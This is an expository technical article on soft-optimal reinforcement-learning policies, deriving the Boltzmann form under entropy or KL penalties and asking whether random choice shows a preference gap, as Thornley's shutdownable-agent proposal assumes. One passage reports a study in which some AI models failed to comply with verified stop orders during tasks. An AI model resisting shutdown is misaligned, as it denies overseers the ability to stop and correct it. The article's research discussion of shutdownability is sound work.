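# Soft-optimal policies: Boltzmann choice over soft Q-values, and what its randomness says about preference

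## When does random choice show that an agent lacks a preference?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In some versions, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions, or minus a penalty for departing from a given pattern of behaviour. The best way to maximise this combined score is to choose at random with particular probabilities, and a rule that does so is called a soft-optimal policy. According to one account in decision theory, the study of rational choice, an agent that chooses at random between two options has no preference between them.

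Suppose an agent faces the same choice between A and B thousands of times, and picks A 73% of the time and B 27%. It may have no settled preference, ranking neither option above the other and choosing by chance. But it may instead be maximising a definite objective. If A is worth more than B, and the agent earns a bonus for spreading its choices, then a 73/27 mix can score higher than every other mix, including always choosing A. A log of the agent's choices would look the same in both cases.

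### States, policies and returns

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A small example with all the parts can be adapted from Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), by changing the labels and filling in the numbers. A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, and the example has three: Start, Good and Bad. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as A or B. In Start, action A leads to Good with probability 0.9 and to Bad with probability 0.1, while B reverses these probabilities. From Good and Bad, the agent returns to Start whatever it does.

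A *reward* is a number that comes with each step, here 1 for a step out of Good and 0 for every other step. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as Start, A, Good, B, Start, B, Bad. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state, such as "in Start, take A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27". A policy is deterministic if every probability in it is 0 or 1. In the example, the 0.73 is the agent's own randomisation, set by its policy, while the 0.9 is outside chance, fixed by the environment.

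The *expected return* of a policy is the total reward along a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories that the policy and the environment can produce. Rewards are discounted by a factor of γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the expected return from Start is 4.26 for the policy "always A in Start" and 3.24 for the 73/27 policy.

Two further quantities measure how a policy spreads its probability. The *entropy* of a policy in a state is

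H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over the available actions. A deterministic choice has entropy 0, the 73/27 split has 0.58, and an even split between two actions has 0.69, the most that two actions allow. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use the same quantity to score how randomly their agents choose, with logarithms to base 2, so that an even split between two options scores exactly 1.

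The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a policy π departs from a fixed reference policy π0:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π0(a)).

The divergence is 0 when the two policies agree. If the reference policy is an even split, the 73/27 split has a divergence of 0.11, and always choosing A has a divergence of 0.69. The divergence is infinite if π gives some probability to an action that π0 never takes. Developers can also use a KL penalty to make an agent choose at random. Thornley and colleagues plan to compare their own training method with alternatives, including a penalty for departing from a random reference policy.

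### Reward alone never requires randomness

In the example, let x be the probability of taking A in Start. The chance of reaching Good is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x, and the expected return is proportional to it. The return is therefore highest at x = 1, and giving any probability to B lowers it. If both actions instead led to Good half the time, the expected return would be the same for every x, so every x from 0 to 1 would be optimal, including 0.73.

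What holds in the example holds in general. Grand-Clément proves that any MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has an optimal policy that is deterministic and looks only at the current state. The proof goes through the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best that any single action can achieve there, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state:

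v(s) = max over a of E[r + γ v(s′)].

This equation has exactly one solution. At each state, the value of a mixture of actions is the weighted average of their separate values, which can't exceed the largest of them, so taking one best action in each state attains v. A policy that depends on the whole past does no better, because at each step it also averages over the same actions. The proof also shows that a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting point if and only if it gives positive probability only to best actions. Such a policy can therefore randomize only among actions that tie for best.

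An agent that maximises reward may randomise between exactly tied actions, but it never has to, and a 73/27 split earns the same expected reward as any other. If a policy must be random to be optimal, one of the assumptions has failed.

Inferring a lack of preference from random choice may assume that the agent can see which state it is in. For example, an agent without memory could be in a corridor of three cells, with the goal in the middle and two end cells that look alike to it. If it always moves in the same direction, it never reaches the goal from the end on that side. If it tosses a coin at each step to choose a direction, it reaches the goal from both ends.

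Or the objective may include something besides reward. Suppose an agent chooses once between A, with reward 1, and B, with reward 0, and its objective is expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Always choosing A scores 1.00, an even split scores 1.19, and choosing A 73% of the time scores 1.31, the maximum. Expected reward alone is a straight line in the probability of choosing A, but adding entropy turns it into a curve that peaks between 0 and 1. The Boltzmann formula, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value, gives the position of the peak. With any positive weight on entropy, the best policy sometimes picks B, but if the weight is cut to a tenth, it does so only about once in 22,000 choices.

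### Complete orderings, indifference and preference gaps

Decision theorists usually begin with the relation "at least as good as". The relation is *transitive* if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. It is *complete* if, of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. A relation with both properties is a complete ordering.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is *indifferent* and the options tie, which a complete ordering allows. If neither is at least as good as the other, the agent has what philosophers call a preferential gap, or *preference gap* for short, and its ordering is incomplete.

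An indifferent agent and an agent with a preference gap can both choose by flipping a coin, so we can't tell them apart from their choices between a single pair of options. The economics paper *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) traces this problem to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness.

A third option helps distinguish indifference from a preference gap. A *sweetening* of an option is a version the agent prefers to the original, and a *souring* is a version it likes less. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer any sweetening of one to the other. For example, someone offered two identical cups of coffee may take either, but will take the left one if there is a dollar under it. An agent with a preference gap between two options will still lack a preference after at least some sweetenings or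 sourings of one of them.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, illustrates the gap with ice cream. On Monday a customer chooses between pistachio and mint, and picks at random. On Tuesday the choice is between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and the customer again picks at random. On Wednesday there is no pistachio, and the customer reliably takes mint with chips over plain mint. The chips are a sweetening of the mint, but adding them did not make the customer reliably choose it over pistachio.

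Indifference cannot produce this pattern. If the customer were indifferent between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chips, transitivity would make the two mints tie, but Wednesday's choice was not a tie. It is also impossible to number the flavours so that preferred flavours get higher numbers, because pistachio would need the same number as both mints, and the mints need different numbers. The gap may still have limits. Thornley's customer would always choose pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint.

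It is disputed whether a rational agent may have such gaps. *Constructive Decision Theory* reports that the usual defence of completeness is that people do choose in the end. That defence looks weak, since the ice cream customer also chose something every day. Savage, Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler all declined to treat completeness as required for rationality, and the paper adds ordinary reasons a comparison may fail, including a lack of time and options with indistinct properties.

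### Thornley's behavioural definition

To run the sweetening test, an observer must already know which choices express a preference. If an agent picks A 73% of the time, the observer could call that a weak preference for A, a strong preference that the agent sometimes acts against, or no preference at all.

Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. On this definition, the 73/27 agent lacks a preference between A and B, and the ice cream customer clearly has a gap. An agent that ends up with a deterministic policy in an MDP has complete preferences by the same definition, as Thornley points out, so ordinary training tends to remove gaps.

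Thornley and colleagues defend their definition partly by noting that decision theorists often define preference by behaviour. The definition makes "preference" shorthand for what the agent does, which is what matters for safety. They also think it fits how people talk, since we tend to say that someone who chooses X 60% of the time has no preference. They say the most important reason is practical. They expect that a capable agent that chooses at random between outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley gives the example of a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

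The argument from ordinary speech is weaker than the others. If an agent chooses one of two options 60% of the time, most people would probably agree that it lacks a preference. But with a small entropy bonus, an agent may choose the less likely option only once in 22,000 choices. Hardly anyone would say that this agent lacks a preference, yet it does under the definition. The definition is all-or-nothing, though in practice Thornley and colleagues work with degrees, and their entropy score would give this agent about 0.0007 out of 1.

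They could have defined preference differently. Their own list of things that preference might involve includes representing one option as more rewarding than another. In that sense, an agent that assigns A the value 1 and B the value 0 prefers A, however often it chooses each one. Bewley and several later writers hold that an agent without a preference sticks with whatever it already has. On that view, a gap in the agent's preferences would produce no randomness. Thornley replies that some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

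This doesn't make the behavioural definition wrong, because Thornley offers it as a technical term and makes no claim about preference in the everyday sense. But it does mean that random choice shows a lack of preference by stipulation, so the substantive claims are about what follows from that lack. It is easy to believe that a customer who doesn't care which flavour comes up would refuse to bribe the server. The same claim needs a separate argument for an agent that values A above B and occasionally picks B because its objective rewards randomness.

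The question became pressing because of the shutdown problem, which is how to train capable agents that do not resist being switched off. Current agents sometimes do resist. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent seven models a verifiable order to stop partway through recorded software tasks, and between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the set of tasks. Two theorems suggest that an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when it shuts down. Thornley therefore proposes to give agents preference gaps between trajectories of different lengths, using rewards that train them to choose among the lengths at random. But if an agent with complete preferences can also choose at random, random choice is not enough to show that an agent has the gaps the proposal relies on.

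## Why is the optimal policy under an entropy or KL penalty a Boltzmann distribution?

The Boltzmann formula gives the optimal 73/27 split for an agent choosing between rewards of 1 and 0 with an entropy bonus. Deriving the formula takes a few lines of algebra and the fact that the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

### A single decision

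Let q(a) be the value of action a, and p(a) the probability that the agent gives it. Suppose that the reference policy π0 gives every available action some probability. The agent loses α for each unit of KL divergence from π0, where α is a positive number, the *penalty weight*. Its *penalised objective* is

F(p) = Σ p(a) q(a) − α KL(p‖π0).

To find the best p, multiply each reference probability by exp(q(a)/α) and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

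p*(a) = π0(a) exp(q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(a) exp(q(a)/α).

This distribution is the *exponential tilt* of π0. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and machine learning researchers usually call it a softmax when the reference is uniform. To see that it maximises F, take logarithms and solve for q:

q(a) = α ln(p*(a)/π0(a)) + α ln Z.

Now average both sides over the actions, using any probabilities p. The last term is the same for every action, so averaging leaves it alone:

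Σ p(a) q(a) = α Σ p(a) ln(p*(a)/π0(a)) + α ln Z.

Finally, subtract the penalty, α Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/π0(a)). The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

F(p) = α ln Z − α KL(p‖p*).

Only the second term depends on p. It is zero at p = p* and lowers the score everywhere else, so p* is the only maximizer, and its score is α ln Z.

KL(p‖p*) is never negative, and it is zero only when p = p*. The proof uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p*(a)/p(a) for each action that p uses, weighting by p(a) and summing over those actions gives −KL(p‖p*) ≤ Σ p*(a) − 1 ≤ 0. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that nothing else is necessary, so the argument uses no derivatives and no theory of convex functions.

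An entropy bonus is a special case. If there are n actions and the reference is uniform, then

KL(p‖π0) = Σ p(a) ln(n p(a)) = ln n − H(p),

so subtracting α KL(p‖π0) is the same as adding αH(p) and then taking away α ln n. The constant lowers every policy's score equally and doesn't move the maximum. For q = (1, 0) and α = 1, the two weights are e and 1, and the best policy is p* = (0.731, 0.269).

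The identity also gives the exact amount by which every other policy falls short of the maximum, so we can use it to rank them. With the entropy bonus, the maximum is ln(e + 1). Always taking A falls 0.31 short, and an even split falls 0.12 short. These shortfalls are the policies' KL divergences from p*.

The agent sometimes takes an action it values less because giving that action a small probability adds far more entropy than it subtracts in expected reward. Moving one thousandth of the probability from A to B lowers expected reward by 0.001 and adds 0.0079 in entropy. If α is smaller, the entropy bonus from moving a thousandth may not outweigh the lost reward, but the bonus from a small enough probability always does, because the entropy added per unit of probability grows without limit as the probability shrinks. The soft-optimal policy therefore has *full support*, meaning that it gives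 a positive probability to every action that the reference policy does. An action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, since using it would bring an infinite penalty.

### The pull of the reference policy

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds:

p*(a)/p*(b) = (π0(a)/π0(b)) × exp((q(a) − q(b))/α).

The optimal policy's odds between two actions are the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in value. With q = (1, 0) and α = 1, the factor is e, about 2.72. An even reference has odds of 1 to 1, which become 2.72 to 1. If the reference is (0.1, 0.9), the odds of 1 to 9 become 2.72 to 9, and p* = (0.232, 0.768). This agent takes the action worth 0 more than three times as often as the action worth 1, so inferring its values from its most frequent action would rank the two actions in the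 wrong order.

The penalty weight decides how far the agent moves from the reference. The table gives the probability of A, the action worth 1.

| Penalty weight α | Reference (0.5, 0.5) | Reference (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.109 |

As α falls towards zero, the multiplier grows without limit and the probability concentrates on the best action. If several actions tie for best, they split the probability in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. As α grows, the multiplier approaches 1 and the policy approaches the reference. The maximum score α ln Z approaches the value of the best action as α falls towards zero, and the average value under the reference policy as α grows.

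With the skewed reference, the agent splits its choices evenly when α is about 0.455. An even split can thus come from two unequal values and a reference that offsets the difference. The size of α is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that 1/α can always be absorbed into the reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving α.

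### From one decision to many

In a Markov decision process, the agent's action also affects which states it reaches later, and the penalty applies again in each of them. The one-decision result still gives the optimal policy in every state, provided that q correctly accounts for future rewards and penalties.

We can solve a task with a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the end. The last choice is a single decision, so the identity gives both the best policy and its score, α ln Z. One step earlier, each action brings an immediate reward and then a state whose best score is already known. Including that score in each action's value makes this choice a single decision too. Levine carries out this backward pass for the entropy bonus, and at every step the objective becomes a constant minus a KL divergence, as it does for a single decision.

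The results are the *soft Bellman equations*:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = α ln Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α).

V(s) is the *soft value* of a state: the highest penalised score that the agent can reach from there. Q(s,a) is the *soft Q-value* of an action in that state. The best policy is the exponential tilt of the reference by the soft Q-values,

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Soft Q(λ)*, state the equations in this form, with a reference policy. They explain that V includes the penalty at the present state but Q leaves it out, because that penalty depends on the agent's whole distribution over actions, not on which action it draws. The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that the logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum over actions.

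In the three-state example, A's probability of leading to Good is 0.8 higher than B's, and the reward of 1 for leaving Good comes a step later, discounted by 0.9. Everything after the return to Start is the same for both actions, so their soft Q-values differ only by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With an even reference, the agent takes A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.72)), or 0.67, when α = 1, and with probability 0.73 when α = 0.72. The 73/27 policy is therefore exactly optimal for a suitable penalty weight, although it gives up almost a quarter of the expected reward.

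### Why there is only one solution

A task with no fixed end has no last step to work back from, so V appears on both sides of the equations. Discounting guarantees that the equations have exactly one solution, whereas without it they might have several or none.

Putting any guess V for the values of all states into the right-hand side of the equations gives new values, TV. Raising the guess in some states can't lower TV anywhere, because averages, exponentials and logarithms preserve order. If the guess rises by the same amount c in every state, each Q-value rises by γc, a factor of exp(γc/α) comes out of the sum, and TV rises by γc.

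Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d in any state. Then W is at most V + d in every state, so TW is at most TV + γd. Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction, so the update shrinks the largest gap from d to at most γd. This makes the update a *contraction*. There can't be two different solutions, because the update would leave both unchanged and yet bring them closer together. A solution exists because each repeated update changes a guess by at most γ times as much as the previous update did, so the guesses converge. With γ = 0.9, fifty updates reduce the error to about half a percent of its original size.

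The solution V is also the best score that any policy can reach. By the one-decision identity, an agent that uses some policy π for one step and then collects V scores V(s) − α KL(π‖π*), with both policies taken at state s. If it uses π for a second step, it loses a similar amount at the next state. If it keeps using π forever, its total shortfall is α times the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences of π from π* at the states it visits. This shortfall is zero only if π agrees with π* in every state it reaches. The argument also covers policies that depend on the whole past, because the same identity holds at each step.

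*Soft policy iteration* is a second way to reach the solution. It starts with any policy, computes that policy's soft Q-values, including all future penalties, and switches to the exponential tilt by those values. By the identity, this switch never lowers the score in any state. The process repeats until the policy stops changing, at which point it satisfies the soft Bellman equations. In the three-state example with α = 1, the even split scores 2.37 from Start. The first switch raises the probability of A to 0.67 and the score to 2.70. This gain of 0.33 is the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one, 0.063, times the discounted number of visits to Start, 5.26. A second round changes nothing because both actions lead back to Start, so the first switch raised their soft Q-values equally.

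Learning algorithms approximate these steps when the agent doesn't know the environment's probabilities. After each observed step, soft Q-learning moves the agent's estimate of Q towards the reward plus the soft value of the next state. If the actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's joints, the sum over actions becomes an integral that is hard to compute. *Soft actor-critic*, a widely used algorithm, deals with this by training a second neural network to choose the actions. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, show that this network's training objective equals α ln Z minus α times its KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy, the same identity as for one decision. They also warn that convergence is guaranteed when the algorithm stores a separate number for each state and action, but generally not when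 it uses neural networks, so a trained agent may come close to the Boltzmann policy without reaching it.

### Soft Q-values are not ordinary Q-values

An ordinary Q-value is the expected reward after an action if the agent makes the reward-maximising choice at every later step. Randomising over these values generally gives a different policy from the soft-optimal one, although the two coincide in the three-state example and at any final decision.

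Suppose Left leads to a state with one action, worth 1, and Right leads to a state with ten actions, each worth 1. There is no discounting and no other reward. The ordinary Q-values are both 1, so a softmax over them takes each action half the time. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, the soft value is ln e = 1 for the state after Left and ln(10e) = 3.30 for the state after Right, so the agent takes Right with probability 10/11. With a KL penalty towards a uniform reference in each state, the soft value after Right is ln(10 × e/10) = 1, and the probability of Right returns to 0.5.

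An entropy bonus rewards the agent for reaching a state with many actions, where its policy can have higher entropy. The KL penalty doesn't, because it is zero for an agent that follows the reference policy, however many actions there are. In a single decision with n actions, the two objectives differ by the constant α ln n. Over several decisions, n can vary from state to state and the agent's policy affects which states it reaches, so the difference is no longer constant. The entropy agent acts as if it received an extra reward of α ln 10, or 2.30, for going right.

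Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, note that the KL objective with a uniform reference equals the entropy objective up to a constant. This holds for their model, in which every state has the same actions and every trajectory has the same length. If the agent can end a task early, the equivalence fails even when every state has the same number of actions, because the constant is added at each step and its total depends on the trajectory's length.

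*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where an entropy bonus reverses the order of two actions. An agent starts at the first of ten states in a row, and at each state it can stop or move on to the next. Stopping gives a reward of 0.9 in the first state, 0.8 in the second, and so on down to 0 in the tenth, where moving on gives 0.5 and also ends the task. The ordinary Q-values in the first state are 0.9 for stopping and 0.8 for moving on, so the agent should stop at once to maximise reward. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, the soft Q-value of stopping is still 0.9, but that of moving on is 2.74, and the agent moves on 86% of the time.

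Most of that 2.74 comes from the number of decisions still ahead. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards an even split at each state lowers the soft Q-value of moving on to 0.71, so the agent moves on 45% of the time. A softmax of the ordinary Q-values gives 48%.

Painter and colleagues raise the example as a fault in MENTS, a planning algorithm that simulates many possible futures and recommends the action with the highest soft Q-value. Given enough simulations, MENTS recommends moving on, which is wrong if only reward matters. They prove that a low enough penalty weight prevents such errors. Their general bound would require α to be below about 0.005 here, which is stricter than this example needs, since the soft Q-values in the first state are in the right order once α is just under 0.14. Their alternative algorithm, Boltzmann Tree Search, keeps the random exploration but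 applies the softmax to ordinary Q-values, and it finds the reward-maximising action at any temperature. Its temperature controls only how widely it searches, and its objective contains no entropy term. A Boltzmann distribution over actions therefore need not be the optimum of any penalised objective over the whole task.

Soft and ordinary Q-values still differ when a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus. Suppose one action leads to a choice between 1 and 0, and another leads to a sure 0.8. The ordinary Q-values are 1 and 0.8, so a softmax over them with α = 1 takes the first action with a probability of 0.55. Ordinary Q-values assume that every later choice will be optimal, but this agent will sometimes take the 0, and it incurs a penalty for favouring the 1. With a uniform reference, the soft value of that choice is ln((e + 1)/2), or 0.62, so the soft-optimal agent takes the first action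 with a probability of only 0.46.

With an entropy bonus, the soft value lies between the value of the best action and that value plus α ln n. With a KL penalty, it can't exceed the value of the best action, because it is a kind of average over the reference policy. Mahajan and Seymour give the entropy limits just after a formula that contains a reference policy, but those limits do not apply to that formula.

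### Whole trajectories

If the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, the formula for single actions extends to whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Each of these contains the exponential of Q(s,a) − V(s), divided by α, and here that difference equals r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). Along the trajectory, each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and only the rewards and the soft value of the first state remain:

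p(τ) = π0(τ) exp((R(τ) − V(s₁))/α).

Here R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and π0(τ) is the product of the reference probabilities of its actions. With an entropy bonus, the factor π0(τ) drops out, and p(τ) is proportional to exp(R(τ)/α). Trajectories with equal total reward are then equally likely, regardless of how many start with each action.

This gives the result for the state with ten actions more quickly. There are eleven trajectories, all worth 1, and ten of them start with Right, so the entropy agent goes right with probability 10/11. A uniform reference gives the left trajectory a probability of 1/2 and each of the ten right trajectories a probability of 1/20, which restores the even split. The row of ten states also has eleven trajectories, ten of which begin by moving on.

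The trajectory formula doesn't give the optimal policy when the environment is random. Suppose Safe always gives a reward of 1, while Gamble gives 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, the soft Bellman equations use the average reward, so the agent should gamble with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or about 0.40.

The obvious extension of the trajectory formula, multiplying exp(R(τ)) by the environment's probability for each outcome, gives a distribution that no policy can produce. Winning the gamble gets a weight of 0.2 × e³ = 4.02, losing it gets 0.8, and playing safe gets 2.72. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.11 and 0.36. The agent would then gamble 64% of the time and win five out of every six gambles, but it controls only whether it gambles, and its chance of winning stays at 0.2. A policy that gambles 64% of the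 time has a reward plus entropy of 1.40, against 1.51 for the soft-optimal policy.

Levine traces the mistake to a particular way of deriving policies from probability theory. Each step is given a yes-or-no variable that is yes with probability proportional to exp(r), and the policy is the distribution over actions given that every variable is yes. In a deterministic environment, this is the soft-optimal policy. In a random environment, conditioning on every variable being yes also makes lucky transitions more probable. The resulting equation replaces the average E[V(s′)] with ln E[exp(V(s′))], which a small chance of a very good outcome can dominate. An agent that followed it would seek out risk, as if it could influence the odds.

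Levine solves this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy vary. Blumenthal and colleagues describe the result geometrically. The obvious extension produces an ideal distribution over trajectories, which policies may be unable to match, and the soft-optimal policy is the one whose trajectory distribution is closest to it in KL divergence. The environment's probabilities cancel in that divergence, leaving the ordinary penalised objective. In the gambling example, the closest policy gambles with probability 0.40, as the soft Bellman equations require.

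Discounting causes a similar problem even if the environment is deterministic. With γ below 1, the intermediate soft values no longer cancel, so the probability of a trajectory is not proportional to the exponential of its discounted return. Levine treats discounting as a 1 − γ chance that the task ends after each step, which explains the problem because random endings make the task itself random.

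The entropy that belongs in the objective is the *causal entropy*, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, made the basis of their method. It is the sum, over all steps, of the entropy of the action given only the states and actions so far:

H = Σ H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1}).

The more familiar conditional entropy measures the uncertainty in the actions given the entire sequence of states, including later ones. An observer who knows that a gamble paid off also knows that the agent gambled. The agent didn't know the outcome when it chose, so the relevant uncertainty is the uncertainty at that moment. Ziebart and colleagues prove that maximising causal entropy leads to a recursion that takes a plain average of the next state's soft value, and that replacing their softened maximum with an ordinary maximum gives standard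 value iteration.

### How the result developed

Researchers in several fields found the exponential form separately. Dymetman credits Hilbert Kappen, who used path integrals from physics in 2005, and Emanuel Todorov, who studied decision processes in which control carries a KL cost. Todorov described such processes as linearly solvable. In a deterministic, undiscounted task it is easy to see why, since taking exponentials in the soft Bellman equations gives

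exp(V(s)/α) = Σ π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/α) exp(V(s′)/α),

and this is a set of linear equations in the unknowns exp(V/α).

Brian Ziebart came to the formula from the opposite direction, by trying to infer rewards from behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used a maximum-entropy distribution to model the routes that drivers take. People's driving is noisy, so usually no strictly optimal policy reproduces it, but many random policies do. Choosing the one with the most entropy adds the fewest extra assumptions. The 2010 paper on causal entropy extended the approach to random environments, and Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), developed it at length. In that work the randomness can represent what the modeller doesn't know. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey justify their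 distribution as the one with the smallest worst-case prediction error, which doesn't require assuming that the agent itself values entropy.

Later work turned the formula into learning algorithms. Mahajan and Seymour's history includes G-learning, which Roy Fox and two co-authors proposed in 2015, and soft Q-learning, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues proposed in 2017. Haarnoja's group followed with soft actor-critic in 2018. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the result. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) assume that such training produces an exponential tilt.

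None of these derivations shows that an agent must have entropy or a KL penalty in its objective. In physics, a theorem about large samples can justify choosing the maximum-entropy distribution that matches certain measured averages, but Blumenthal and colleagues write that maximum entropy is a postulate in reinforcement learning. Designers add the term because it helps an agent explore and makes its behaviour more robust, and the Boltzmann policy follows from that choice.

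## Does the penalised objective rank every policy, and what kind of ranking is it?

The penalised objective ranks every policy, with the soft-optimal policy at the top. It gives each policy π a single score J(π), its expected discounted reward minus α times its expected discounted penalties. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so the scores put all policies in a complete ordering. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) makes this point about every objective that scores policies with a number, including reward minus a penalty.

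The table scores four policies for one choice between A, worth 1, and B, worth 0, with an entropy bonus and α = 1.

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal (73/27) | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.193 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalised objective ranks a fair coin above always taking the better action, A, whenever α is above 0.72. When α = 1, a policy that takes A 35% of the time ties with always taking A. This tie is indifference rather than a preference gap, because a slightly better policy, which takes A 36% of the time, beats always taking A.

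A KL penalty can reorder the deterministic policies too. If the reference policy takes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, always taking A scores −1.30 and always taking B scores −0.11, even though A is worth more. If the reference never takes some action, every policy that gives that action positive probability scores minus infinity. The ordering is still complete, with those policies tied at the bottom.

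Researchers also use the scores to compare policies that aren't optimal. Dandapanthula and colleagues study language models trained on a substitute for the true reward, and grade each model by its penalised score under the true reward. In their simplest example, good outputs are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the substitute gives bad outputs a positive reward. Suppose this reward is 1, α is 0.2, and the original model produces bad outputs 1% of the time. A model trained on the substitute then produces them 60% of the time and scores −1.02, while the original model scores −0.01. So by this measure training made the model much worse.

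### How far each policy falls short

A policy's shortfall from the maximum is α times its discounted KL divergence from π*, added up along the policy's own path:

J(π*) − J(π) = α E_π[Σ γ^t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π*(·|s_t))].

This is the *regret identity*, which follows from applying the one-decision identity at every step. Liu (2026) states it in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* for a KL penalty with any reference policy that gives every action nonzero probability. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for the entropy bonus.

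In the three-state example, with an even reference and α = 1, always taking A diverges from π* by 0.397 at each of the 5.26 discounted visits to Start. It therefore scores 0.62, which is 2.09 below the maximum. The even split scores 2.37, so here too it ranks above always taking A, the better action.

The expectation runs over the states that π visits, so a bad choice in a state counts in proportion to how often π reaches that state. Suppose an agent can stop, for a reward of 0, or enter a room where it chooses between C, worth 1, and D, worth 0. With an entropy bonus, α = 1 and no discounting, the soft-optimal policy enters with probability 0.79 and then takes C with probability 0.73. A policy that enters equally often but always takes D scores 1.03 below the soft-optimal policy. A policy that never enters scores 1.55 below it, whatever it would have done in the room.

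An optimal policy has no shortfall, so in every state it can reach, it matches π* and takes each action the reference allows with positive probability. Two optimal policies can therefore differ only in states that neither can reach.

Policies close to π* score nearly as well as π* does. In the one-step example, an agent that overestimates A's value by 0.1 and applies the Boltzmann formula loses 0.00095. With an overestimate of 0.2, it loses 0.0037, almost four times as much. Liu shows that, as a result, an agent learning from sampled transitions can come within a small distance ε of the best score using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, rather than the 1/ε² needed without the penalty.

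### Mixtures that beat both of their parts

An expected-utility maximiser gives each outcome a numerical utility and ranks lotteries over outcomes by their average utility. A ranking can be complete without having this form, and the ranking of policies by penalised score is one such ranking.

Suppose A and B are both worth 1. Always taking either one scores 1. Choosing between them with equal probability has the same expected reward plus an entropy bonus of α ln 2, so with α = 1 it scores 1.69. No assignment of utilities to the two outcomes can rank the mixture above two equally good options, because its expected utility would be the average of two equal numbers.

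John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries comes from expected utility if and only if it satisfies four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity. A third, continuity, requires that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z ties with Y. The fourth, *independence*, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

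The penalised score satisfies continuity in a single decision if the reference gives every action some probability, because it then varies without jumps. It fails independence. When "always A" and "always B" tie, independence requires that they still tie after each is mixed half and half with "always B". The first mixture is an even split between A and B, and the second is still "always B", but the even split scores α ln 2 more.

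The ranking also fails *betweenness*, a weaker condition that some alternatives to expected utility keep even though they give up independence. Betweenness requires a mixture of two options to rank no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse. The ranking fails this condition even when the two actions aren't tied. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the fair coin still ranks above both.

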